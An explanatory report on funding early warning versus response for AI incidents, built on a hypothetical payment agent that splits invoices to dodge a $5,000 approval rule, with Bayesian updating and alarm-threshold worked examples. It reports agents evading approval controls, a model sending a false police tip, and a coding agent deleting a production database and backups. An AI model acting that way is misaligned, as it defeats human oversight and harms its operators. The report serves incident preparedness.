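# Allocating resources between early warning and response for AI incidents

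## Early warning, response and the delays in an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or takes significant actions that nobody authorised. Examples range from a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to an AI agent (a system that acts on its own through tools such as a browser or a bank account) deleting a company's data. Companies and governments preparing for incidents can spend money on two broad things, early warning and response. *Early warning* is any activity that reveals a threat sooner, before or during the harm, such as running tests, using monitoring software or having staff read complaints. *Response* means the actions that stop, limit or repair harm once someone has decided to act, such as switching a system off or restoring lost data. Response can't begin until someone notices the problem, and noticing it early helps only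 if someone can act in time. How to split the money therefore depends largely on how long each stage of an incident takes.

### One incident, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and any payment above $5,000 needs a manager's approval. On 1 June, after a software update, the agent starts splitting large invoices into payments small enough to avoid approval. Some of these invoices are fraudulent, and a manager would have refused them. The company loses about $20,000 a day.

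An incident begins on 1 June. On 4 June the payment software logs the first signal, an odd run of small transfers, but nobody opens the log. On 11 June an accountant notices the pattern and tells the head of finance. The *detection delay*, the time between the start of an incident and when the responsible people learn of it, is ten days. It consists of three days without a signal and seven days in which the signal goes unread. The company would need a better monitor to shorten the first period and a person with time to read the log to shorten the second.

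Staff spend three days checking whether the transfers are wrong and working out how to pay the honest suppliers while the agent is off. They decide to suspend the agent on 14 June, so the *decision delay*, from learning of the incident to deciding to act, is three days. Revoking the agent's access to the bank account and cancelling the queued payments takes one more day. This is the *response time*, which runs from the decision to the end of the harm.

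The wholesaler tells the agent's developer on 22 June, eleven days after the head of finance heard the news. The wait adds nothing to the wholesaler's own losses, but other customers may be running the same update, and for them the wait is part of the detection delay. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case in which a model that the AI company Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the police in July. The company detected this in late September, and the police were told in early October.

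Some laws set deadlines for this last step. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents, while California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

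Specialists divide the sequence in slightly different places. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists detection, verification, containment, threat neutralisation and recovery. Verification, which means confirming that the incident is real, falls inside the decision delay as defined here. Containment and neutralisation are worth separating because the incident can resume if containment is lifted while the cause is still there. The European Commission's draft report form has fields for an incident's start, end and detection dates. An analyst can use these to work out the detection delay, but not how the remaining time divides between deciding and acting. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the form doesn't define "end date", which could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

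### Harm already under way

Once an incident has begun, a rough estimate of the harm is:

harm ≈ damage per day × (detection delay + decision delay + response time)

For the wholesaler that is $20,000 × (10 + 3 + 1), or $280,000. A day saved is worth $20,000 whichever of the three delays it comes from. Detection took ten of the fourteen days, so there is more to cut there, but where the next dollar should go also depends on how much it costs to shorten each delay. If those ten days are expensive to shorten and a written rule about who may suspend the agent would cut the three days of argument to one, the money is better spent on the rule.

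The estimate assumes that damage accumulates at a steady rate, but often it doesn't. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, notes that late or badly coordinated intervention there can let one failure set off others. When each day does more damage than the last, cutting any of the delays removes the most damaging days, so the simple product understates the benefit of speed. Damage can also arrive all at once. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent deleted a firm's production database and its backups in nine seconds. No person could have detected this quickly enough to save the data, so only prevention, or a copy kept out of the agent's reach, would have helped much.

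For fast incidents, people can make the decision in advance. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could run faster than human decision-making, and recommends "circuit-breakers" for accidental loss of control, meaning automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. A circuit-breaker brings the decision delay close to zero, but a false alarm then causes a real shutdown because no one checks it first. Where an AI system is deliberately working against its operators, Gruetzemacher prefers graduated steps that people authorise and keep verifying, although these are slower than an automatic cut-off.

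### Warning before harm begins

Some signals come before there is any harm. An engineer at the wholesaler might have found the fault while testing the update. The *lead time* is the time between a warning and the start of the harm it warns of, and the warning can prevent all of the harm only if

lead time ≥ decision delay + response time

Before harm begins, response time means the time the chosen action needs to take effect. The wholesaler needs three days to decide and one to act, so a warning five days ahead would have saved the whole $280,000. A warning two days ahead would have left two days of losses, or $40,000. An advance warning counts as a negative detection delay, so warnings that come before and after harm begins can be measured on the same scale.

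The condition also means that a warning's value depends on how quickly people can act on it. If the wholesaler could decide and act in one day, the two-day warning would have been enough. Spending on faster response can therefore make use of warnings that now come too late, and a company that needs at least a month to act gets little from a monitor that gives a week's warning.

A correct warning can still come too late to act on. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models watch videos and must warn of danger, most models' valid first warnings left a median of only 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to intervene. Two models had medians above three seconds, probably because they warned so often that some warnings happened to come early. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation between states also has to come early enough for joint containment to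 help.

### Prevention is a separate purchase

Prevention lowers the chance that an incident starts. Early warning and response reduce the harm from incidents that do start, though a warning that comes early enough can also stop one from starting. If the wholesaler had given its agent no way to split a payment, the incident would not have happened.

Many safety programmes include both prevention and response. In October 2026 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The guidance has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The "prepare" stage includes limits on an agent's network access, which are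 prevention, as well as mechanisms for quickly terminating an agent and drills for staff, which are response measures paid for in advance. A budget that follows such headings will not show how much is spent on prevention and how much on response.

Two publications from 2026 give reasons not to put all resources into prevention. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Jackson expects AI agents, which act fast inside systems that are already complex, to produce "normal accidents" of this kind. In the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judged from the growth in misuse and malfunctions that prevention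 alone was not enough. They made societal resilience, which includes incident response, a separate pillar of their agenda. Both arguments imply that some incidents will get past prevention, but neither shows how much to move out of prevention.

### What counts as an incident or a near miss

The October guidance gives the US government's definitions for one important class of AI incident. It uses the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI. A *control incident* occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A *near miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control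 incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system is the source. An incident can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without instructions. A control incident can also occur without a cybersecurity incident, and NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The wholesaler's agent fits that description. If a fraudster had hidden text in an invoice telling the agent to split the payment (a trick known as prompt injection), the agencies would count the action as instructed, and it would not be the primary cause of a control incident.

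"AI incident" is used more broadly here, to include harm from misuse and ordinary malfunction as well. Official definitions vary a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU's category of "serious incident" is limited mainly to harm that has already happened, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts near harm. This difference matters for early warning because a near miss provides a signal with almost no damage. Sidhu and colleagues knew of no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, though other high-risk industries collect them routinely.

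### False alarms and missed alarms

A *false alarm* is an alert with no real threat behind it. A *missed alarm* is a real threat that produced no alert, or an alert too late to use. Making a monitor more sensitive usually means fewer missed alarms but more false ones. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) reports results for a model that tried to predict rare episodes in individual financial securities up to ten trading days ahead. Raising the target rate of false alerts from 0.5 to 2 per security per year increased the share of episodes caught from 11.5% to 42.5%, and the median warning time from 5.4 to 6.5 trading days.

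Greater sensitivity does not always add many valid warnings. In *PaSBench-Video*, the more sensitive models mostly replaced missed warnings with ones that came too early, before the danger was visible.

False alarms are hard to count. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) describes a system that checks conditions every half hour and counts an alert as a false alarm if no new icing starts within a set period. This rule works for weather, but for a threat that people can stop, it would count every successful intervention as a false alarm. Some false alarms are also less wrong than others. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (2022), a study of COVID-19 outbreaks, puts false alarms that preceded a rise in cases in a separate category. An alert about a near miss is similar because the threat was real.

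False alarms take up staff time and reduce trust. *AWARE* (2025), on emergency warnings, cites evidence from severe weather linking false alarms to less protective action and less trust in later warnings. A history of false alarms therefore lengthens the decision delay when the next real alarm comes. Automated monitors can also miss incidents. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services that Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed. Sidhu and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of gaps in automated coverage.

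### Who spends the money

Three kinds of decision maker face this choice, and they control different parts of the sequence.

An AI developer can observe its own tests and much of the traffic to its models. For early warning, it can fund tests of dangerous capabilities, monitors that watch agents at work, outside auditors, and a channel for outsiders to report problems. For response, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends restricting or revoking access to a model, lining up outside experts in advance and rehearsing emergencies. A developer can also set shut-down policies. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the October guidance also calls for executives to be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, and to make those decisions only once they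 know the risks. That could slow decisions down. A developer could avoid most of the delay by letting software stop a single agent at once and leaving the decision to restart to executives.

An organisation that uses AI, like the wholesaler, usually can't inspect the model, but it can pay for logs, alerts and people to read them. Its response options are mostly local: disabling an application, cutting the links between the AI system and other software, or working with the provider, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests. It can also keep a manual way of doing the job, which makes it much easier to decide to switch the AI system off.

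A government sees less of any single system but more of the whole field. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) described AI emergency preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive threats to national security, which covers both early warning and response. Testing institutes and mandatory incident reports provide early warning. For response, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on whether they have emergency plans that cover AI, arrangements between agencies, exercises, experience of real incidents and reviews afterwards. It is easy to mistake spending on early warning for spending on response. A presentation at a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), included a warning against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

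The division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists it as future work. Until it is settled, an alert can be delayed wherever it is unclear who should handle it.

Response also has to be in place before anyone knows which incident it is for. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 government capabilities against a range of imagined AI crises. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in the time available unless it had prepared beforehand. The study was a small pilot with at most two ratings for each capability, and they treat the results as tentative. But if the results are even roughly right, a government that waits for a warning before it funds the response will often fail the lead-time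 condition, however good the warning is.

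## Updating beliefs about when harm will come and how bad it will be

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act, but the people who receive one rarely know how much time they have, or even whether the threat is real. They have to work with probabilities, which should change with each new signal. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the size of the change.

### Bayes' rule

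Suppose the wholesaler has repaired its payment agent and now runs a detector over the payment log every week. A threat is "developing" when something has gone wrong with the agent, such as a new fault or an outsider feeding it false invoices, but the company hasn't lost any money yet. The head of finance thinks there is a 10% chance that a threat is developing. This is her *prior*, her estimate before she takes a new signal into account. The detector alerts in 60% of weeks with a developing threat and in 5% of weeks without one.

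This week it alerts. In 1,000 weeks like this one, a threat would be developing in 100, and the detector would alert in 60 of those. There would be no threat in the other 900, but the detector would still alert in 45 of them. So 60 of the 105 alerts would be real, and the probability of a threat is now 57%. This is the *posterior*, the probability after taking the signal into account. As a formula, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

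P(threat | alert) = P(alert | threat) × P(threat) / P(alert)

= (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.57

The detector would be silent in 40 of the weeks with a threat and 855 of the weeks without one, so a silent week lowers the probability of a threat to 40/895, or 4.5%.

Working in odds is often quicker. The prior odds are 1 to 9. An alert is twelve times as likely with a threat as without one (60% against 5%), and multiplying the odds by this *likelihood ratio* gives 12 to 9, or 57% again. The ratio can also be used to compare improvements to a detector. Halving the false alarms would double the ratio to 24 and raise the probability of a threat after an alert to 73%. Catching every threat, with false alarms unchanged, would raise the ratio only to 20 and the probability to 69%. But if the detector never missed a threat, the absence of an alert would rule one out, which reducing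 false alarms can't do.

### A threat that moves through stages

So far we have treated the threat as either present or absent, but a decision maker also needs to know when the harm might start. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) designed a model for intelligence analysts that turns a stream of signals into a forecast of dates. They illustrated it with the days before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

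The model starts with *fixed unknowns*, facts that the analyst doesn't know and that don't change during the crisis, typically an adversary's intentions and capabilities. The crisis also has a *hidden state*, the stage it is in, which the analyst can't observe directly. The probability of moving from one stage to another depends on the current stage and the fixed unknowns. In the wholesaler's case, the stages are quiet, developing and harm. One fixed unknown might be whether a fraudster is involved, because a fraudster could move faster than an ordinary fault would spread. The analyst sees only noisy signals of the stage, from sources that may be unreliable.

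Every week the analyst first moves the old belief forward, allowing for the chance that the crisis has changed stage, and then applies Bayes' rule to the new signal:

new belief in stage x ∝ P(signal | x) × sum over stages y of [old belief in y × P(y moves to x)]

The sign ∝ means that the analyst rescales the results so that they add up to one. Statisticians call this the forward algorithm. Blum and Paté-Cornell's modification deals with doubts about the source. They replace P(signal | x) with an average over how credible the source might be:

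P(signal | x) = sum over credibility levels r of [P(r) × P(signal | r, x)]

Suppose the wholesaler's detector has a one in five chance of being broken, and a broken detector alerts in 5% of weeks whether or not there is a threat. An alert then raises the probability of a threat to 52% instead of 57%, and silence lowers it only to 5.6%. The alert also raises the probability that the detector works from 80% to 89%, because a broken one would seldom have alerted. When the analyst's view of a source changes, all its earlier reports need reinterpreting, so Blum and Paté-Cornell rerun the calculation from that source's first report. Likewise, a company that finds a monitor is broken should stop treating its months of silence as evidence that there was no threat.

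The analyst carries out these steps for every possible value of the fixed unknowns and averages the results, giving more weight to the values that fit the signals better. The result is π, a list of probabilities for the present stage. The *first-passage formula* turns this list into a distribution over the date of harm:

P(harm first begins in week τ) = the harm entry of [(π × P^(τ−1)) with its harm entry set to zero] × P

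Here P is the table of weekly probabilities of moving from one stage to another, and P^(τ−1) applies it τ−1 times. Setting the harm entry to zero removes the cases in which harm has already begun, so the last step counts only new arrivals in the harm stage. If there are several kinds of harm, the analyst repeats the calculation for each and adds the results.

The same structure can describe an AI system in use. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose treating the risk from a deployed system as hidden states, one each for its data, hardware and model. Software would keep re-estimating these states from the system's behaviour. They separate these slow-changing states from a fast-changing one that tracks ordinary changes in behaviour, so that one day of unusual behaviour isn't mistaken for a lasting rise in risk.

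### The example, week by week

Suppose a quiet situation has a 5% chance each week of becoming a developing threat, and a developing threat has a 25% chance each week of causing harm. A developing threat doesn't go away by itself.

After an alert, the chance of harm within one week is 57% × 25%, or 14%. For the second week, the head of finance needs the probability that a threat is developing at the start of that week and hasn't yet caused harm. This is 57% × 75% for a threat that was already there, plus 43% × 5% for a new one, or 45% in total. The chance of harm in the second week is a quarter of that, or 11%, so the chance of harm within two weeks is 26% (before rounding, 14.3% plus 11.3%). The same steps give the rest of the table.

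| Signal this week | Harm within 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no detector) | 2.5% | 5.5% | 8.8% | 12% |
| Alert | 14% | 26% | 34% | 42% |
| Silence | 1.1% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 8.9% |

The wholesaler needs four days to decide and act. After an alert, there is an 86% chance that at least a week remains, so the wholesaler will probably act in time. A company that needed four weeks would have a 42% chance of being too late even if it started at once. The alert multiplies the one-week risk by almost six but the four-week risk by less than three and a half, because it is about the present stage and new threats can arise later.

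If a week passes after the alert without harm, the probability of a developing threat falls from 57% to 52.5%. The week without harm is slight evidence against a threat, although a new one may have started in the meantime. A second alert would now raise the probability to 93%, while no alert would lower it to 32%. With these numbers, a long run of weeks without alerts would bring the probability down to about 3% but not to zero, because there is a 5% chance each week that a new threat will start.

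### Updating severity along with timing

Now suppose four in five threats are mild, such as a fault that pays some invoices twice, and one in five is severe, such as a fraudster taking over the agent's bank account. Fraudsters cover their tracks, so the detector alerts in 40% of weeks with a severe threat and 65% of weeks with a mild one. The average across all threats is still 60%, so none of the earlier figures change.

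| | Before the signal | After an alert | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat developing | 8% | 50% | 3.1% |
| Severe threat developing | 2% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Share of threats that are severe | 20% | 13% | 30% |
| Severe harm within two weeks | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

An alert raises the probability of a severe threat, but it raises the probability of a mild one even more. If there is no alert, the total risk falls, and severe threats make up a larger share of what remains. A company that tracked only the overall probability would see it fall from 10% to 4.5% and might relax, although the chance of severe harm in the next two weeks has fallen only from 1.1% to 0.8%.

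In this table, mild and severe threats cause harm at the same pace. If severe threats took longer, with a 10% chance of causing harm each week against 25% for mild ones, the passing of time would also be evidence of severity. If a threat was present when the detector alerted and had caused no harm four weeks later, the chance that it was severe would have risen from 13% to 24%, even without further signals, because most mild threats would have caused harm by then.

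GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives a real example of a capability signal changing beliefs about severity. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. A pilot survey asked cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters about worms that destroy data, then asked them to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the kind of exploit such worms need. Their median estimate of the chance that a single worm would do at least $10 billion of damage during 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage that year rose two- to fivefold. If the original probability was small, a tripling corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about three, a much weaker signal than the wholesaler's alert. It could still matter more, given the sums involved. The sample was small, and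 GovAI describes all the estimates as highly uncertain.

### Bayesian networks for AI-enabled cyber threats

The wholesaler has one detector and three stages, but an assessment of whether AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous has to combine many kinds of evidence about many variables. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram for combining this evidence. Each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written phishing emails, with a probability for each possible value. Arrows show which variables influence which. When someone enters new evidence at one node, software applies Bayes' rule to update the probabilities at the others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses Bayesian networks because they can combine data with expert judgement and still work when some variables are unobserved.

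*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model poses too much risk. Many AI companies now set capability thresholds, under which a model counts as safe until it can do a certain task and as risky once it can. This doesn't show how close a model is to the threshold or how certain anyone is about that. With a Bayesian network, a company could estimate the probability that a model has crossed the threshold and revise the estimate after every test or attack.

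Their main illustration is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. In the sketched network, nodes for the fluency of AI-written messages and for the strength of email filters, among others, determine the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues list the evidence that could supply the numbers:

- benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and red teaming, in which testers try to get past its safeguards
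- threat intelligence, including the price and availability of malicious AI services on black markets
- past counts of phishing attacks, and studies of how much AI helps attackers at different skill levels
- tests of defences, such as how much accuracy a filter loses against personalised AI messages and how fast defenders contain an attack
- expert opinion, where data are missing

GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests less obvious indicators: AI-generated code in malware samples, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour market for fraud.

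An analyst can combine an expert's estimate with data by treating the estimate as if it came from a small set of observations. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of employees would click on an AI-written message, and the analyst gives this the weight of 20 cases, or six clicks out of 20. If a later trial finds 40 clicks out of 80, the combined estimate is 46 out of 100. The expert's estimate has less influence as more data arrive.

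Murray and others had already put numbers into networks of this kind. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), they modelled nine types of attack, using an AI model's benchmark scores as the evidence. The scores change the estimates in this product:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

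P(success) is the product of the success rates of each step, because the attacker has to complete them all. An attack with five steps that each work half the time succeeds 3% of the time. If each step works 70% of the time, the attack succeeds 17% of the time, so modest help at every step greatly raises the chance of success. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk above a baseline without AI. These networks estimate damage per year at a given level of capability, so predicting when harm will come also requires a forecast of when AI will reach that level.

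The estimates are not reliable enough to act on, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them for decisions. Nine experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate experts. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increases total risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's.

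Experts may not need to break the problem into pieces. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a 2026 post by SaferAI, which led the work, argued that showing experts the AI model and asking them directly about total damage would be more accurate. Experts would then allow for things the networks leave out, such as attackers trying harder when attacks pay well and defenders spending more when losses mount. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It conceded that treating the behaviour of attackers and defenders as fixed was probably its risk models' biggest drawback, and said it would like to try both methods and use the broad estimates to calibrate the detailed ones. Using both seems right, because the detailed network shows which estimate to change when a new signal arrives, and asking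 about total damage directly can reveal that the network's total is implausible.

Checking a network against reality is harder. SaferAI had not yet compared its models with incident data. Jackson and colleagues suggest several tests, including whether a network covers every important variable, whether its results agree with red-teaming exercises, and whether it would have predicted real attacks from the information available beforehand. Every network of this type also needs a way to turn test results into probabilities, but they found no standard one.

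### How much depends on the prior

People with different priors can see the same alert and still disagree. The wholesaler's alert raises a 1% prior to 11% and a 30% prior to 84%. A second alert, from an independent detector with the same error rates, would raise them to 59% and 98%. Good evidence brings people's estimates closer together, but for a rare and fast threat it may not arrive in time.

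Experts and the public have different priors about harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June on the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 35% among the public. Raising the public's median to the experts' would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about three. Assuming such an event happens, the experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' median of 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

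The survey forecasts also depend on a fixed unknown, the speed of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of a much larger AI-caused catastrophe, one that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, at 1% by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Evidence that settled how fast AI was advancing would therefore change this forecast considerably, even if no harm had occurred.

In Blum and Paté-Cornell's historical case, replacing their prior with one that treated all targets and degrees of urgency as equally likely cut the probability of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December 1941 from 0.71 to 0.16. They point out that their method processes information consistently but can't reveal that the probabilities an analyst put in were wrong. The method also treats some unknowns as fixed, and if one changes, the analyst has to start again with a new prior. That may happen often with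 AI, because a software update can change a system's capabilities overnight.

Data on near misses can improve priors when disasters are rare. Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a scheme in which Australian anaesthetists anonymously reported problems during operations. The first 1,000 reports included 80 disconnected breathing circuits. Assuming that anaesthetists reported one case in ten, the analysts estimated the risk of a disconnection at about 7 in 10,000 operations. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted scheme of this kind, so a prior for AI incidents has to rest more on judgement.

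Risk estimates also depend on which near misses people count. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a colleague estimated the risk of an accident caused by the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, drawing on the poorly bonded tiles that technicians found during maintenance. A NASA contractor later counted tiles lost in flight instead. The shuttle had lost only one in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After the shuttle lost two more tiles, the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000. An event that has happened only once is too rare to base a rate on, even if it is closer to the disaster.

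### Signals that share a source

Two alerts are stronger evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose the wholesaler buys a second monitor that reads the same payment log as the first. If the two monitors were independent, alerts from both would raise the probability of a threat from 10% to 94%. But if the second only repeats the first, the probability is still 57%, as it was after one alert, and anyone who treats them as separate evidence will be far too confident.

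Blum and Paté-Cornell treat dependent sources as one source, with more levels of credibility to reflect its parts. But this requires knowing where each signal came from, and they admit that assuming an unidentified source is a new one may be dubious.

Reports that share a bias, like reports that draw on the same log, are not independent evidence. Jackson and colleagues warn that reports from the security industry may exaggerate some threats to create demand, and recommend combining many different sources. This helps against a single bad report, but ten companies selling the same product don't provide ten independent signals. An independent measurement of the same threat would be more informative than a report from an eleventh such company.

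### Crises that nobody has imagined

Bayes' rule can only move probability between possibilities that someone has listed. An unlisted possibility has, in effect, a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their model produces alerts only for crises that "have already been imagined", so they consider it better suited to warning of an imminent attack than to long-range warning.

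Leaving out possible explanations can even make a strange signal seem reassuring. Suppose the wholesaler's log shows something that occurs in 1% of quiet weeks and 0.1% of weeks with a known type of threat. If those are the only two possibilities considered, the probability of a threat drops from 10% to about 1%. But neither explanation fits well, so a sensible person would wonder whether something else was going on.

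One remedy is to add "something else" to the list. If it has a prior of 1%, taken from the quiet weeks, and would produce the strange signal half the time, its posterior is 36%, enough to justify a closer look. The weakness is that someone has to guess how often a threat they can't describe would produce a given signal.

Listing more crises in detail also helps, but it takes work. Blum and Paté-Cornell's historical case needed about 14,000 probability assessments, although simple rules and automatic routines produced most of them. They note that an analyst can reduce the number by leaving out aspects of the crisis, but the more the analyst leaves out, the greater the risk of missing one that matters.

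## Deciding when to raise the alarm

After one alert, the wholesaler's head of finance thinks there is a 57% chance that a threat is developing. Whether she should suspend the payment agent also depends on what that would cost and how much of the loss it would prevent.

### The probability that justifies a response

Suppose a threat that nobody stops costs the wholesaler $100,000 on average, and a response costs $20,000 in staff time and late payments to suppliers. In thousands of dollars, the loss is 100 and the response costs 20. If p is the probability of a threat, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × 100. A response that averts 90 of the 100 has a total expected cost of 20 + p × 10, so it is the better choice when

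20 + p × 10 < p × 100, which means p > 20/90, or 22%

The general rule is to respond when

P(threat) × loss averted > cost of responding

The loss averted depends heavily on how quickly the wholesaler responds. With a 25% chance of harm each week, a developing threat has an 85% chance of staying harmless for the four days the wholesaler needs to decide and act. The response still limits harm that begins sooner, and it averts a loss of about 90 when both cases are counted. If the wholesaler instead had to wait four weeks for the agent's developer to supply a fix, the threat would have only a 32% chance of staying harmless that long. This slower response would avert about 30, raising the threshold to 20/30, or 67%.

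At a 57% chance of a threat, the fast response is worth starting because its expected gain is 31 (57% × 90, minus 20). The slow response would lose 3 on average, so a company with only that option should not start it on this alert alone, even though a threat is more likely than not.

Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same threshold. Responding to a false alarm wastes 20. Failing to respond to a real threat gives up a net gain of 70, because the company would have spent 20 to avert a loss of 90. The threshold is therefore 20/(20 + 70), or 22%. It is below 50% whenever missing a real threat costs more than responding to a false alarm.

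The threshold also determines how strong a signal has to be. If the prior probability of a threat is 10%, a signal must be at least 2.6 times as likely when there is a threat as when there isn't to justify the fast response, and at least 18 times as likely to justify the slow one. The wholesaler's alert is 12 times as likely, so it justifies the fast response but not the slow one.

Weather forecasters use a simpler version, the cost-loss rule, which assumes that a response averts the whole loss. Roulston and Smith apply it to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Each alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. The three sheep at risk are worth $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false, so an alarm can be set well and still have a high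 rate of false alarms.

The threshold falls as the potential loss grows. If the wholesaler stood to lose 1,000 and a response costing 20 would avert 900 of that, the threshold would be 2.2%. The chance of a threat is still 4.5% after a week without an alert, so the company should act without waiting for one, which in practice would mean making the precaution permanent.

### Waiting for another signal

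The threshold compares responding now with never responding, but the head of finance can also wait a week for the detector's next reading. Waiting helps only if that reading could change her decision, and harm may begin in the meantime.

With the fast response, the next signal can't change her decision. Her probability would be 93% after a second alert and 32% after silence, both above the 22% threshold, so she would respond either way. There is a 14% chance that harm begins during the week. If responding after that would save nothing, the expected loss from waiting is 14% × 70, or about 10.

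With the slow response, the second signal does matter, because 67% lies between 32% and 93%. The table gives each option's expected gain over never responding, excluding threats that begin during the week.

| | Threshold | Respond at once | Wait a week, respond only to a second alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast response (averts 90) | 22% | +31 | +18 |
| Slow response (averts 30) | 67% | −3 | +2 |

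Waiting can be right even when the probability is above the threshold. Suppose the first alert had raised the probability only to 25%. The fast response would then have an expected gain of 2.5 if the company started it at once, and about 7 if the company waited and responded only to a second alert. With these numbers, responding at once is better only if the probability is above 33%. If a developing threat had a 50% chance of causing harm each week and the response still averted 90, this cutoff would fall to 28%, because waiting is more dangerous when harm is likely to come sooner.

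In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst repeats this comparison in every period, for every type of alert and every date on which she might give it. If an alert today has the lowest expected cost, she raises the alarm. If an alert at a later date does, she waits for the next signal and calculates again. Delay has a benefit in the model because decision makers prefer to postpone the cost of responding, while giving an alert earlier than the response requires brings no extra benefit.

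They also assume that the crisis will happen eventually, so an alert can be premature but never entirely false. This assumption fits a war that everyone expects better than AI incidents, where many suspected threats turn out to be nothing.

### Radio silence before Pearl Harbor

In late November 1941, analysts in the US Navy's War Plans Division had to decide whether to warn of a Japanese carrier attack, and where. Blum and Paté-Cornell reconstruct the decision from 27 November, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. They consider six possible targets: Oahu, Manila Bay in the Philippines, Singapore, Borneo, Thailand and the Kuril Islands. Using military memos of the time, they estimate prior probabilities of 6.2% for Oahu and 55% for Manila Bay. Then diplomacy between the United States and Japan broke down, and reports arrived that Japan was forming two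 naval task forces. Updating on this news raises the probabilities to 9.5% for Oahu and 85.5% for Manila Bay.

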